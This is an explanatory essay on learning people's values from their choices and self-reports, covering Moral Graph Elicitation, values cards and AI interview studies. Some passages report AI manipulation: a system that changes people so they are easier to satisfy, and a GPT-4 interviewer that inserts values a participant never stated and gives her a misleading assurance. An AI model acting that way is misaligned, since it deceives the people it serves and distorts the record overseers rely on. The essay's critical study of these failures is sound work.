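Choices are hard to interpret when two explanations are both plausible. A renter who has renewed her lease on a main road five years in a row may like the location, or she may hate the noise and keep putting off the move. Many methods for learning from behaviour assume that people make mistakes at random. Such a method might give her a 73% chance of renewing each year if she would rather stay and a 27% chance if she would rather leave. Each renewal then multiplies the odds that she prefers to stay by about 2.7, and five renewals multiply them by nearly 150. If she has been procrastinating, the method now gives a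 high probability to the wrong preference, and another renewal will raise it further.

### Whether her own account can supply the missing assumption

The assistant could ask her. If she answers "I keep meaning to move", she has told it something about her planner (the way she turns values into choices) as well as her values.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show why this kind of information helps. Alice has a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing as though his is stronger. If she is judging by the cards, she expects to win, so she probably wants his money. If she is judging by his confidence, she expects to lose, so perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win. She makes the same call either way, but her reasoning differs. If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code, provided its labels meant what they seemed to mean. If she were human,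 one could ask what she thought Bob was holding.

Strictly speaking, though, an answer is a kind of behaviour. A planner that ignores the renter's values and produces five lease renewals could also produce the sentence "I keep meaning to move". The theorem therefore still applies even if developers add her reports to the record. They have to assume something they can't establish from the record, for example that people usually want what they sincerely say they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They argue that people must already share some of them, because people often agree about what somebody else wants and when that person is being irrational.

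We can reasonably assume that sincere reports are usually true, but we still have to decide which report to use when they differ. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. They also cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a set of gambles where people disagree about which choice is rational. Some participants changed their minds after the researchers argued for one of the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system can't simply adopt a person's assessment of her own rationality.

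The renter's account could vary from week to week and still make clear that love for the street is not why she renewed her lease. Reports seem most useful for choosing among a few plausible explanations, and much less useful for measuring exactly how biased she is.

### Treating a sentence as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to put choices and sentences into the same calculation. They treat anything a person does to guide a system, from comparing two options to switching off a robot, as noisy evidence about a hidden reward function $r$. The person picks a signal $c$ from a set $C$ of signals she could have given. A "grounding function" $\psi$ translates each signal into the outcomes $\xi$ it could lead to. The probability that she picks $c$ is

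$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,E_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(\beta\,E_{\xi\sim\psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

She is more likely to give a signal the better the outcomes it would bring on average. When the only signals are choosing one flat or the other, this reduces to the formula that Morris and colleagues fitted to people's choices between homes, with $\beta$ playing the same role.

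For an example with words, take three flats: one quiet and small, one noisy and large, and one quiet and large. The renter can ask for "quiet", "large", or "quiet and large", and the assistant will offer her any flat that fits, with equal probability. The average reward from each request depends on what she cares about:

| Request | She cares only about quiet | She cares equally about quiet and size |
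|---|---|---|
| "Quiet" | 1 | 0.75 |
| "Large" | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| "Quiet and large" | 1 | 1 |

With $\beta$ at 5, she would say just "quiet" 48% of the time if she cares only about quiet, and 18% of the time if she cares about both quiet and size. If the assistant started with equal probabilities for the two, it should now assign 73% to her caring only about quiet, because she could have mentioned size and didn't.

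If the app instead lets her tick only one box, she would tick "quiet" 92% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, so the probability rises only to 65%. The same word is weaker evidence because she had no way to ask for both. Developers therefore need to record the options she had as well as her answer. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the set of options can lead to worse inferences.

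The formula also assumes that the speaker knows what she wants well enough to compare the results of different requests, and that she knows how the assistant will interpret each one. It assumes that her mistakes are random, which rules out a consistent bias such as the effect of position on the stocking shoppers' choices. And it assumes that she speaks to get a good result rather than to describe herself truthfully.

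Many first-person reports are also not requests. "I felt tense in the bedroom" doesn't specify any set of flats, so developers would have to invent a grounding for it, and their conclusions would depend on their choice. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a system with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

Their framework does give the assistant a principled way to decide what to ask for next, by picking the type of feedback it expects to learn most from. In their simulations, demonstrations of good behaviour were the most informative at first, and comparisons between two options became more useful later. The assistant might similarly let the renter pick freely from a long list of flats, then ask her to compare close pairs.

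### Pooling two estimates of one weight

Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that the signals' errors are independent once the reward function is fixed. When the errors follow bell curves, multiplying amounts to taking a weighted average. A small example shows how much the result depends on independence.

Suppose we estimate the renter's weight on quiet at 0.6 from her choices, with a standard error (the typical size of the mistake) of 0.2, and at 0.3 from her report, with a standard error of 0.1. We are assuming that her report is more precise than her choices. This is plausible when she has made few choices, because people's reports were fairly accurate in the home-rental experiments.

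Call the two estimates $x$ (choices) and $y$ (report), and let the pooled estimate be $\lambda x+(1-\lambda)y$. The two shares add up to 1, so if each estimate is right on average, the pooled one is too. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the pooled estimate is

$$\lambda^2\sigma_x^2+(1-\lambda)^2\sigma_y^2+2\lambda(1-\lambda)\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the share for the choices that makes this variance smallest:

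$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma_y^2-\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2-2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}$$

*Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (Valassi and Chierici, 2013) gives the version for any number of estimates. Physicists use this version to combine results from different experiments.

With independent errors, $\rho=0$ and $\lambda=0.01/0.05=0.2$. The pooled estimate is $0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.3=0.36$. Its variance is $0.04\times0.04+0.64\times0.01=0.008$, so its standard error is about 0.09. Adding the choices moves the estimate slightly and makes it slightly more precise.

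With a correlation of 0.5, $\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y$ is $0.5\times0.2\times0.1=0.01$. The numerator is then $0.01-0.01=0$, so the choices get no share. The pooled estimate is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1, the same as from the report alone.

*Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) describes how to split each estimate's error into a part it shares with the other estimate and a part of its own, which explains this result. Here the shared part has a variance of 0.01, which is the report's entire variance. The choices therefore contain all of the report's error plus more of their own, so combining them with the report doesn't improve the estimate.

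Stronger correlations produce odder results:

| Correlation of errors | Share given to choices | Pooled weight on quiet | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | −0.94 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

At 0.8 the pooled estimate is lower than both of the estimates it combines. The shared error affects the choices more than the report, so if the choices gave the higher estimate, the shared error probably pushed both estimates up, and the true weight is probably below the reported one. But this inference depends on the figure of 0.8 being right. *Combining parameter values or $p$-values* (2017) warns that the result is sensitive to the assumed errors and correlations, and that combining highly correlated values may not be sensible. In the last row, the assistant would be almost certain that the renter barely cares about quiet,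 although neither source suggested it.

Developers who assume fully correlated errors to be cautious can end up overstating the precision of the pooled estimate. Valassi and Chierici show that beyond a certain point, assuming a higher correlation makes the estimate look more precise. In the renter's case that point is 0.5, where the standard error is largest. Developers who don't know the correlation could use her report alone. They would lose little precision, because even with independent errors, adding her choices only reduces the standard error from 0.10 to 0.09.

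The errors in choices and reports could easily be correlated. The renter may remember what she picked and base the weight she reports on that, or she may have done both tasks during a week of roadworks. Developers could estimate the correlation by collecting choices and reports from the same people on several days and checking whether the two rise and fall together. This would work only if people's actual concern for quiet stayed about the same over those days.

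### An error in both sources

The averaging also assumes that neither source is wrong in a consistent direction. Let the renter's true weight be $q$, and suppose both sources are off by the same amount $b$, with random errors $e_x$ and $e_y$ on top. Then

$$\lambda(q+b+e_x)+(1-\lambda)(q+b+e_y)=q+b+\lambda e_x+(1-\lambda)e_y$$

The random errors shrink as data accumulate, but $b$ passes through unchanged, because the shares add up to 1.

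One likely cause of such a bias, which Li takes from the economist Amartya Sen, is that people adjust their preferences to what they can get. A renter who could never afford a quiet street may stop looking for one and come to say that noise doesn't bother her. If the true weight she gives to quiet is 0.6 and this adjustment lowers the weight shown by both her choices and her reports by 0.3, the estimate will settle on 0.3 even with a thousand more of each. The agreement between the two sources would also falsely reassure developers, just as a brain marker's agreement with the reports it was trained on can falsely reassure researchers.

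To find the bias, we need a third source of evidence that doesn't share it. The assistant could arrange for the renter to spend a month in a quiet flat at her usual rent, then see whether she wants to move back.

### Choosing what one doesn't expect to make one happier

Pooling reports and choices makes sense only if they measure the same thing. They may not, particularly if the assistant asks the renter which flat would make her happier and then treats the answer as a report of what she values.

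In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tested how often people would choose an option other than the one they think would make them happier. They surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. Respondents read about pairs of options, such as a job that pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep and one that pays $140,000 but allows only 6. Most said both which option they would choose and which would give them a happier or more satisfying life, while some answered only one of the two questions.

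The answers agreed 83% of the time. The disagreements tended to go in one direction, as these figures for the students show. The figures exclude students who expected no difference in happiness.

| First option or second option | Happier with first, would choose second | Happier with second, would choose first |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income | 23% | 1% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 35% | 3% |
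| A sociable college or a highly selective one | 22% | 3% |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 12% | 5% |
| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |

In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured money more in their choices than in their predictions of happiness. Benjamin and colleagues included the fruit scenario as a check, because they expected happiness to be the only consideration there.

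The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. Expected happiness was by far the best predictor of choice, but sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped to predict it. Happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other aspects raised this to 41%. For the choice between a passion and a practical career, the increase was much larger, from 24% to 37%. Happiness may therefore be a good guide to small decisions but a worse one to the decisions people most want help with.

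People who choose an option they expect to make them less happy could be making a mistake. UCLA Anderson Review's *The unhappy quest for a happiness index* raises another possibility, that scientists have misread what people want. The students' answers mostly support this second explanation. Only 7% said their own choice of this kind was a mistake, and 23% thought they would regret it. But when Benjamin and colleagues asked which option people would want themselves to choose, the answer differed from their expected choice 28% of the time. This suggests that a fair number of people expect to fall short of their own standards, whether or not happiness is involved.

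Respondents never had to take either job, so the survey compares two kinds of self-report, not self-reports with behaviour. Asking the same people both questions may also have exaggerated the disagreement. The gap between the share of people choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier averaged 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 when different people answered each. An assistant that asked the renter both questions together might likewise prompt the renter to answer them differently.

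### What to do when report and choice conflict

A conflict may be only noise. The renter's two estimates, 0.6 and 0.3, differ by 0.3. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.04+0.01}$, or about 0.22. A gap this large would then occur by chance nearly a fifth of the time, so pooling the estimates is fine.

If each estimate had a standard error of 0.05, the same gap would be more than four standard errors wide. Pooling would give 0.45 with a standard error of less than 0.04, a precise figure that neither source supports. *Practical Statistics* (2017), a guide for physicists, warns against combining such discrepant measurements and suggests looking for something that changed between them, such as a detector that somebody switched off. The renter may have considered her sister's visits when choosing but only herself when answering. Or quiet may matter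 a lot to her before a shift and very little at weekends, in which case an average would be wrong for both.

The assistant could also test the two estimates on new flats. Suppose her weight on size is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 5, as in the earlier courtyard example, and the assistant offers her a tiny, silent flat and a huge, noisy one. She will take the silent one 73% of the time if her weight on quiet is 0.6, and 38% if it is 0.3. One choice would shift the odds between the two estimates by a factor of only about two, so the assistant would need to offer several such pairs. Even then, it would learn what she tends to choose, but not whether she endorses choosing that way.

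For that, it has to show her the conflict. It could say that she rated quiet as fairly unimportant but has turned down most of the noisy flats, and ask how to interpret this. The question should not suggest whether her rating or her choices are the mistake. She might say that she hadn't noticed, that those flats were also overpriced, or that she is trying to be less fussy. The last answer would be a reason to follow her report over her choices. Benjamin and colleagues mention that self-reports may reveal preferences better than real choices do in situations involving temptation, social pressure or bargaining within a family.

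How much this matters depends on what the assistant is about to do. It can rank tonight's listings based on her choices, since it can correct any mistake tomorrow. It should ask her before helping her sign a two-year lease, because that is harder to undo.

### Honesty once answers decide the outcome

All of this assumes that the renter tries to answer truthfully. She has less reason to do so when her answer determines what she gets, particularly if she has to share the result with someone else.

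Suppose the renter and her flatmate are looking for a new place together. Each tells the assistant how quiet a street they want, from 0 to 10, and it aims for the average. The renter wants 8 and the flatmate wants 4, so honest answers would give 6. But if the renter says 10, the average rises to 7, which she prefers. If the flatmate then says 0, the average falls to 5, and neither can do better by changing their own answer. The assistant's record now wrongly describes one person as demanding silence and the other as wanting as much noise as possible.

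Using the middle answer instead of the average can remove the temptation to exaggerate. If a third flatmate who wants 6 joins them, honest answers again give 6, and the renter can't raise this by saying 10 because her answer is already above the middle. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that rules of this kind give people no reason to lie when everyone has one ideal point on a line and likes options less the further they are from it. But the rule ignores how strongly people feel, so a flatmate who can't sleep through traffic has no more influence than one with a mild preference.

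No rule of this kind works for every decision. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if three or more options can win and people may rank them in any order, every voting rule that doesn't involve chance either makes one person a dictator or sometimes rewards somebody for giving a false ranking. Charging people for what they get can help, but it brings back the problem that a pound means less to a rich flatmate than to a poor one.

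Even a renter with an assistant of her own may distort her answers. If it keeps sending her tiny courtyard flats, she might try to stop it by saying that quiet hardly matters. Her 0.3 would then be meant to correct the assistant's behaviour rather than describe her values. This is sensible under Jeon and colleagues' formula, since she picks the words that will get her better flats. The assistant misreads her only if it is wrong about how she expects it to react. She may also hide her concern for quiet if she suspects that the letting agent will see her answers and raise the rent.

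People can also change their choices when they know how those choices will be used. Someone who knows that her clicks shape her recommendations may avoid opening a listing that she is merely curious about. Signing a lease for show is much more expensive than skipping a click, which is a good reason to keep costly choices in the record alongside reports.

The assistant can also distort the record. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. In their model, a system that is unsure what a person wants can sometimes raise its expected score by changing her into someone easier to satisfy. If developers reward an assistant for matching flats to the renter's stated weights, it could raise its score by persuading her to state weights that are easier to match.

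Developers could measure some of the exaggeration directly by telling a random half of users that their answers will affect which flats they are offered, and the other half, truthfully, that they won't. If the first group rates the importance of quiet at 9 on average and the second at 7, the difference probably comes from having something to gain. It could also arise because the second group had less reason to think about the question and answered carelessly, so the developers should check whether those users' answers still predict the flats they go on to rent.

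## AI interviews that turn people's accounts into data for AI systems

The assistant can compare the renter's answers with her choices only if somebody has asked her good questions, and skilled interviewers are expensive. A language model can interview thousands of people cheaply and sort their answers. Some researchers now use such interviews to decide how AI systems should behave, and others use them to build simulations of the people interviewed. In both cases a model asks the questions and writes up the answers, so a person may accept a description of her values that the model suggested to her.

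### From a conversation to a values card

The most developed method of this kind is Moral Graph Elicitation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, present it as a way to produce an alignment target, meaning a body of data that developers can turn into a training objective. They don't ask people which answer a chatbot should give to a divisive question. They ask what it should take into account when it answers. The steps are:

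1. A participant picks a difficult question that someone might put to a chatbot and writes how the chatbot should respond.
2. GPT-4 interviews her. If she offers a rule or a slogan, it asks what good thing the rule protects. It may also ask about a choice she made herself, or about someone she admires, and what she or that person paid attention to.
3. The model lists what she attended to, checks that these things matter to her for their own sake, and writes a values card with a title, a one-line summary and a few things to attend to.
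4. Software looks for an existing card with the same content. If it finds one, the participant sees that card instead of her own.
5. She accepts the card or asks for changes.
6. She reads three short stories about people who moved from one card's value to another's, and judges whether each person became wiser.

Cards are meant to be more specific than single words. An assistant that stored only the word "honesty" could not distinguish between three people who all say they value it but attend to different things. One might watch for doubts about her evidence, another for phrasing that a listener could misread, and a third for a bodily sense that her words ring true.

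### What the method takes from Taylor and Chang

The cards' idea of a value comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Suppose someone is choosing a restaurant where she will meet an old friend. She needs one that is open, and she wants one where they can talk intimately. Only the second criterion is a value, because it expresses something she cherishes. Taylor thought people use such criteria to see one option as noble and another as shallow, not just to prefer one. Klingefjord and colleagues narrow this to a set of things that a person attends to together when choosing, if the person considers attending to them part of living well.

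This definition relies heavily on the participant's self-knowledge. She has to know what she attended to, and the home-rental experiments suggest that people can often report this when the features are laid out in front of them. She also has to judge which of these things matter for their own sake, but the experiments did not test that.

Taylor and another philosopher, Ruth Chang, also describe how values can improve. Taylor argues that a new value can correct an error or omission in an old one. Chang argues that two conflicting values may both turn out to be parts of a more comprehensive one. The renter might feel torn between quiet and living near her sister, then realise that she wants a home that leaves her enough energy for the people she loves. She would then see that quiet matters most after a night shift. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context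 if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second in that context.

The moral graph records these judgements. Each card is a point, and an arrow runs from one card to another when participants broadly agree that the second is wiser in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), an early report from the Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the method, explains that the team dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered.

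To find the leading cards, the team used PageRank, a formula devised for ranking web pages. It gives card $v$ the score

$$R(v)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{u\to v}\frac{R(u)}{L(u)}$$

where $N$ is the number of cards, $L(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving card $u$, and $d$ is usually 0.85. Suppose there are five cards. Arrows run from three of them to card A, and one arrow runs from A to card B. Before any rescaling, the first three cards score 0.03 each, A scores about 0.107 and B about 0.121. B wins with one arrow against A's three, because it inherits A's support. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking those people the same question.

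The inheritance assumes that people who preferred A to the first three cards would also accept B, even though they may never have seen B. The team found some support for this assumption over a single step and says longer chains need more research.

### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics. Participants could choose from three prompts. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent whose 10-year-old ignores his homework and spends all his time at the computer asks how to make him behave. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

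The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. Merging similar cards left 85, joined by 100 arrows. Afterwards, participants answered a survey:

| Response | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Thought their own card had a fair place in the graph | 89% |
| Gained respect for the other participants | 75.2% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

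Two comparison groups of 300 people used Pol.is, a website where participants write statements and vote on one another's. They gave lower ratings on every relevant question.

The graph also showed surprisingly little conflict. The Meaning Alignment Institute considered 71 possible arrows that had enough votes and dropped only two because people disagreed about their direction. Republicans and Democrats who started from different cards often agreed that a third card was wiser than either.

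The stories may have produced some of this agreement. In the parenting case, most people thought it wiser to ignite a child's curiosity than to inspire discipline. They had read a story whose narrator wears himself out with routines, then talks to a friend about astronomy and happily spends hours learning about it. GPT-4 wrote the story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. It could presumably write an equally appealing story about a curious person who never finished anything until she learned discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's bias could affect the graph and that they don't know how much a convincing story sways people. They could test this by showing a random half of participants a story about the opposite change. If most people approved of both changes, the arrow would mostly reflect the stories and be very weak evidence about which value is wiser.

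The team hoped that the values of people with relevant experience would rise through the graph. In the 60 conversations where a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of them. As more judgements came in, this card rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, and it concerns only one card and one prompt.

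Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether cards apply beyond the prompt that produced them. Participants picked cards from their own prompt 38.2% of the time and cards from other prompts 38.3% of the time. The team takes this as evidence that the cards generalise. It could also mean that many cards are too general to give the specific guidance that was supposed to be their advantage over written principles.

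### One interview and the card it produced

One published interview shows how a participant's words can become a card. The team's software rated her opening response the most ideological of all the responses to the abortion prompt. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, and that an abortion would be murder. When the interviewer asked about a difficult decision she had faced herself, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant, and would have had an abortion because she was in college and more concerned about herself. GPT-4 eventually wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", which would have ChatGPT help users follow their religious beliefs.

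| What the card tells ChatGPT to attend to | Closest thing the participant had said |
|---|---|
| Situations where a user's religious beliefs guide decisions | The Bible shows Christians what to do in almost any circumstance |
| Feelings of loyalty and blessing | She had felt scared and worried, and reading the Bible makes her more confident |
| Actions that fit the user's beliefs | Reading the Bible keeps Christians on the right path |
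| Consequences of not following those beliefs | She had not fully considered the outcome of her actions |

She never mentioned loyalty or blessing. Confidence came up only because the AI interviewer asked whether the Bible made her more confident, and she said yes. Micro-phenomenological interviewers are trained to avoid questions like that.

The card also leaves out her statements that she tries to think about how others would feel and that she believes life is sacred. Her belief that life is sacred looks like something she considers important for its own sake, which is what the method is supposed to find. Klingefjord and colleagues treat her opening message as ideology and count its absence from the card as a success. They could reply that the question was how a chatbot should talk to a stranger, and that people who disagree about abortion can still agree about that. But if an interviewer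 removes the beliefs that divide people, it's less impressive that the resulting cards fit together.

She also objected to the card. She accepted it only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The interviewer assured her that the card wouldn't guide conversations with everyone, but she said no again. When it asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, she said yes, but only with fellow Christians. The interviewer thanked her for submitting her value and left the card unchanged. Its assurance was misleading, since the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted to use the graph to train a single model for people of all ideologies.

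### What people's approval shows

Most interviews may have gone better than this one, and 89.1% is a high figure, but it has several possible explanations. The card may be accurate, or the interviewer may have persuaded the participant to accept it. The participant may have been pleased to be listened to for a quarter of an hour, which could also explain why people rated the method above a voting website. Or the card may be one that almost anybody would accept.

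The team's procedure for merging cards provides some evidence about the last possibility. A participant whose new card resembled an existing one saw the existing card, which GPT-4 had written after interviewing someone else. When Klingefjord and colleagues later asked participants about their merged cards, 95% said the card represented them well. These people may have shared values, but people also accept generic descriptions of themselves. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer reported giving all his students the same personality sketch after telling them that each sketch was individual. On average, they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5. To tell shared values from vague cards, researchers would also need to measure how often people approve of cards that should not fit them.

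The paper gives two inconsistent definitions of the other 89%. In the main text, it is the share of people who thought their card's position was fair after seeing one neighbouring card that others judged wiser and one that others judged less wise. In an appendix, it is the share of people with a "less wise" card who endorsed the winning card ahead of their own. The appendix's claim is much stronger, because someone can think the result is fair and still prefer their own card.

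Participants also judged only the process, since nobody had trained a model on their cards. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike.

### What the institute and others have built since

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that AI systems and institutions should be aligned with people's values at the same time. It isn't enough, they argue, for each AI system to serve its operator, because companies, markets and governments can also distort what people want. For example, a person's wish for connection becomes an engagement score for a recommender system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors.

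Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick models of value", which specify what can count as a value and how values relate to one another without fixing which values people should hold. Values cards are one of their main examples. An assistant using such a model might ask someone interested in healthy living whether she cares about joy in physical activity or about her test results. Intermediaries might negotiate on behalf of thousands of consumers and pay a fitness company for its members' vitality instead of their subscriptions. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical. Under a similar arrangement, a landlord whose income depended on tenants' accounts of their flourishing would have a new reason to influence those accounts.

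Edelman and colleagues see a related danger in systems that store values as ordinary text. After a long conversation, it is hard to separate what a user would have said unprompted from what a model suggested and she accepted. Her satisfaction may reflect either a successful interview or subtle manipulation. The researchers think more structure would help. Structure can exclude a slogan or a passing whim, but GPT-4 still added loyalty and blessing to a card in the approved format. They say it is an open question how to tell genuine moral assistance from manipulation.

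The Meaning Alignment Institute has also released *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 fine-tuned to answer harmful, painful or exploratory questions. It marks parts of its answers with the considerations that supposedly inspired them. However, the training conversations were synthetic. A language model followed a chain of prompts to work out what was important in each situation, so WiseLLama-8B learned from the format of the cards and not from the 500 participants' accounts. The institute's *Research Applications* page likewise lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as the basis for this kind of fine-tuning.

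In his funding proposal, *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised an evaluation by crowd workers and an academic paper. His final report on the grant gives no results. The model's page mentions no evaluation and says the model has no accompanying paper. There is therefore no published evidence yet that training on people's values cards produces a model they prefer.

### Twenty people look at an AI's picture of their values

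Two 2026 papers look more closely at how people react when an AI system describes their values. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted for a month with Day, a humanlike chatbot, averaging 159 exchanges each. They then spent two hours examining the system's interpretation of them.

First, participants explored a map of the topics they had discussed, with links to the conversations. Next, they read answers to dilemmas from four AI personas meant to represent them, and rated the answers without knowing which persona gave which. One persona was based on their chats, one on their answers to a values questionnaire, and one on the reverse of their values, while the fourth was random. Finally, they compared the questionnaire's chart of their values with one the AI had inferred from their chats, and could read the AI's explanation for its chart.

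By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. With so few people, the true share in a similar population could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The count of 13 also measures belief rather than accuracy. For accuracy, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.58 between the values the AI inferred and the questionnaire, and 63.6% of the AI's estimates fell within one point of the participant's answer.

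These numbers need a baseline, because two sets of random answers on the questionnaire's six-point scale would fall within a point of each other 44% of the time. Most people also rate kindness to those close to them above power, so a system can predict much of a questionnaire without learning anything about the person who filled it in. Comparing each AI portrait with other participants' questionnaires as well would show how much of the agreement is specific to the person. The personas need a similar comparison. Those based on chats reached 77% alignment with participants on personalised questions, against 25% for those with reversed values, but it is much easier to distinguish a person from someone with opposite values than from another participant.

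Five of the 20 preferred the AI's portrait to their own questionnaire results. Some had good reasons, such as one who realised that she had misread several questions. Another said she always picked something in the middle, a habit she attributed to Korean norms. In these cases, the AI may have corrected an error in the questionnaire results. But others found the AI's explanations so persuasive that they revised their view of themselves on the spot, and several noticed this happening. One participant thought the AI might have picked up what she really believed and not just what she wanted. That possibility led Yun and colleagues to worry that such a system could talk people into views they do not hold. They call this danger "weaponized empathy", meaning that the memory and personal attention that make a chatbot seem understanding can also be used to persuade.

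Both kinds of participant said that the AI's chart was better than their own, so a developer can't tell from that preference which kind a participant was. The conversations behind the chart weren't neutral, because Day was programmed with conversational goals. In a related study, half of the 22 participants felt that Day had an agenda of its own.

### Simulated people and their real answers

One way to avoid relying on approval is to make the AI predict something. Joon Sung Park, Carolyn Zou and colleagues did this in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

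On the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, the simulations gave the participant's answer about 69% of the time. Participants repeated their own answers about 81% of the time when asked again, so the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves, a score of 0.85. Simulations that knew only a person's age, sex, race and politics scored 0.71. The interviews therefore improved accuracy considerably, but those four facts alone were enough to achieve most of it. The interview-based simulations were worse at predicting what people did in economic games, scoring 0.66.

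A later test, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), had less favourable results. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built simulations from people's detailed answers to earlier surveys, then ran 19 new studies with both the people and the simulations. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers averaged only about 0.2.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different measures. Suppose eight out of ten people answer yes to a question, and people give the same answer 90% of the time when asked again. A simulation that answers yes for everyone is right 80% of the time and scores 0.89 on Park and colleagues' measure. But it shows no correlation with people's answers, because its own answer never varies. Park and colleagues' measure may be enough for a developer who wants to know what the public thinks, but the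 renter's assistant needs to be tested on correlation, because it has to account for how she differs from other renters.

Researchers have also tried this on values in a narrower area. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), participants played a role-playing game about privacy. A few days later they answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer to get half off at a café. The researchers compared these answers with predictions GPT made with and without an anthropological framework for interpreting the game, which is a sensible way to test whether the interpretation helps.

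Anthropic's interview studies are far larger but include no such test. For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025), the company had its model Claude interview 1,250 professionals about their work with AI. *What 81,000 People Want from AI* (2026) reports interviews with Claude users in 159 countries. With 81,000 people, random sampling error on a percentage is at most about a third of a percentage point, but a large sample doesn't correct bias caused by the interviewer's wording. The participants had also all chosen to use Claude, so they don't represent the public.

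In the smaller study, about 65% of the professionals said that AI mainly assisted them rather than taking over their tasks, whereas Anthropic's records of Claude conversations showed 47% assistance and 49% automation. The professionals may have misdescribed their habits, or the records may cover different kinds of users or miss the work people do after a conversation ends. Anthropic could have distinguished between these explanations by comparing each professional's account with that person's Claude conversations, if that person agreed.

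### Four checks on an AI interview

Developers could test whether an interview has captured something about a particular person with four checks, none of which needs new technology.

| Check | What researchers have done |
|---|---|
| Interview the same person again | Park and colleagues repeated their surveys but not their interviews. The values-card trial had one interview per person. |
| Change the interviewer model | No reported test in the studies above. GPT-4 conducted all the values-card interviews. |
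| Have people pick their own card from among others' | Yun and colleagues ran a partial version with their blind personas. |
| Predict choices the interviewer has not seen | Park and colleagues, Peng and colleagues and *Beyond Value Elicitation* did this. Nobody has reported it for values cards. |

Researchers could combine the first two checks. A month after the first interview, a random half of participants would talk to the same model and the other half to a model from another company. Neither model would see the card from the first interview. People who didn't know which cards came from the same participant would then judge whether each pair expressed the same value.

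Some cards will match by luck, so the researchers also need to know how often cards from two different people match. If the observed rate is $p_o$ and the chance rate is $p_e$, the kappa statistic is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose 50% of pairs match when the model stays the same, 30% match when it changes, and 10% of cards from different people match. Then $\kappa$ is 0.44 with the same model and 0.22 with a different one, so changing the interviewer halves the agreement beyond chance. That would suggest that much of what looked like a stable value came from the first model. Some new cards, however, may reflect a change in the person's thinking rather than an error. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's survey, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, and some may have kept thinking afterward. Showing people both cards without dates and asking which fits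 better would help identify these cases.

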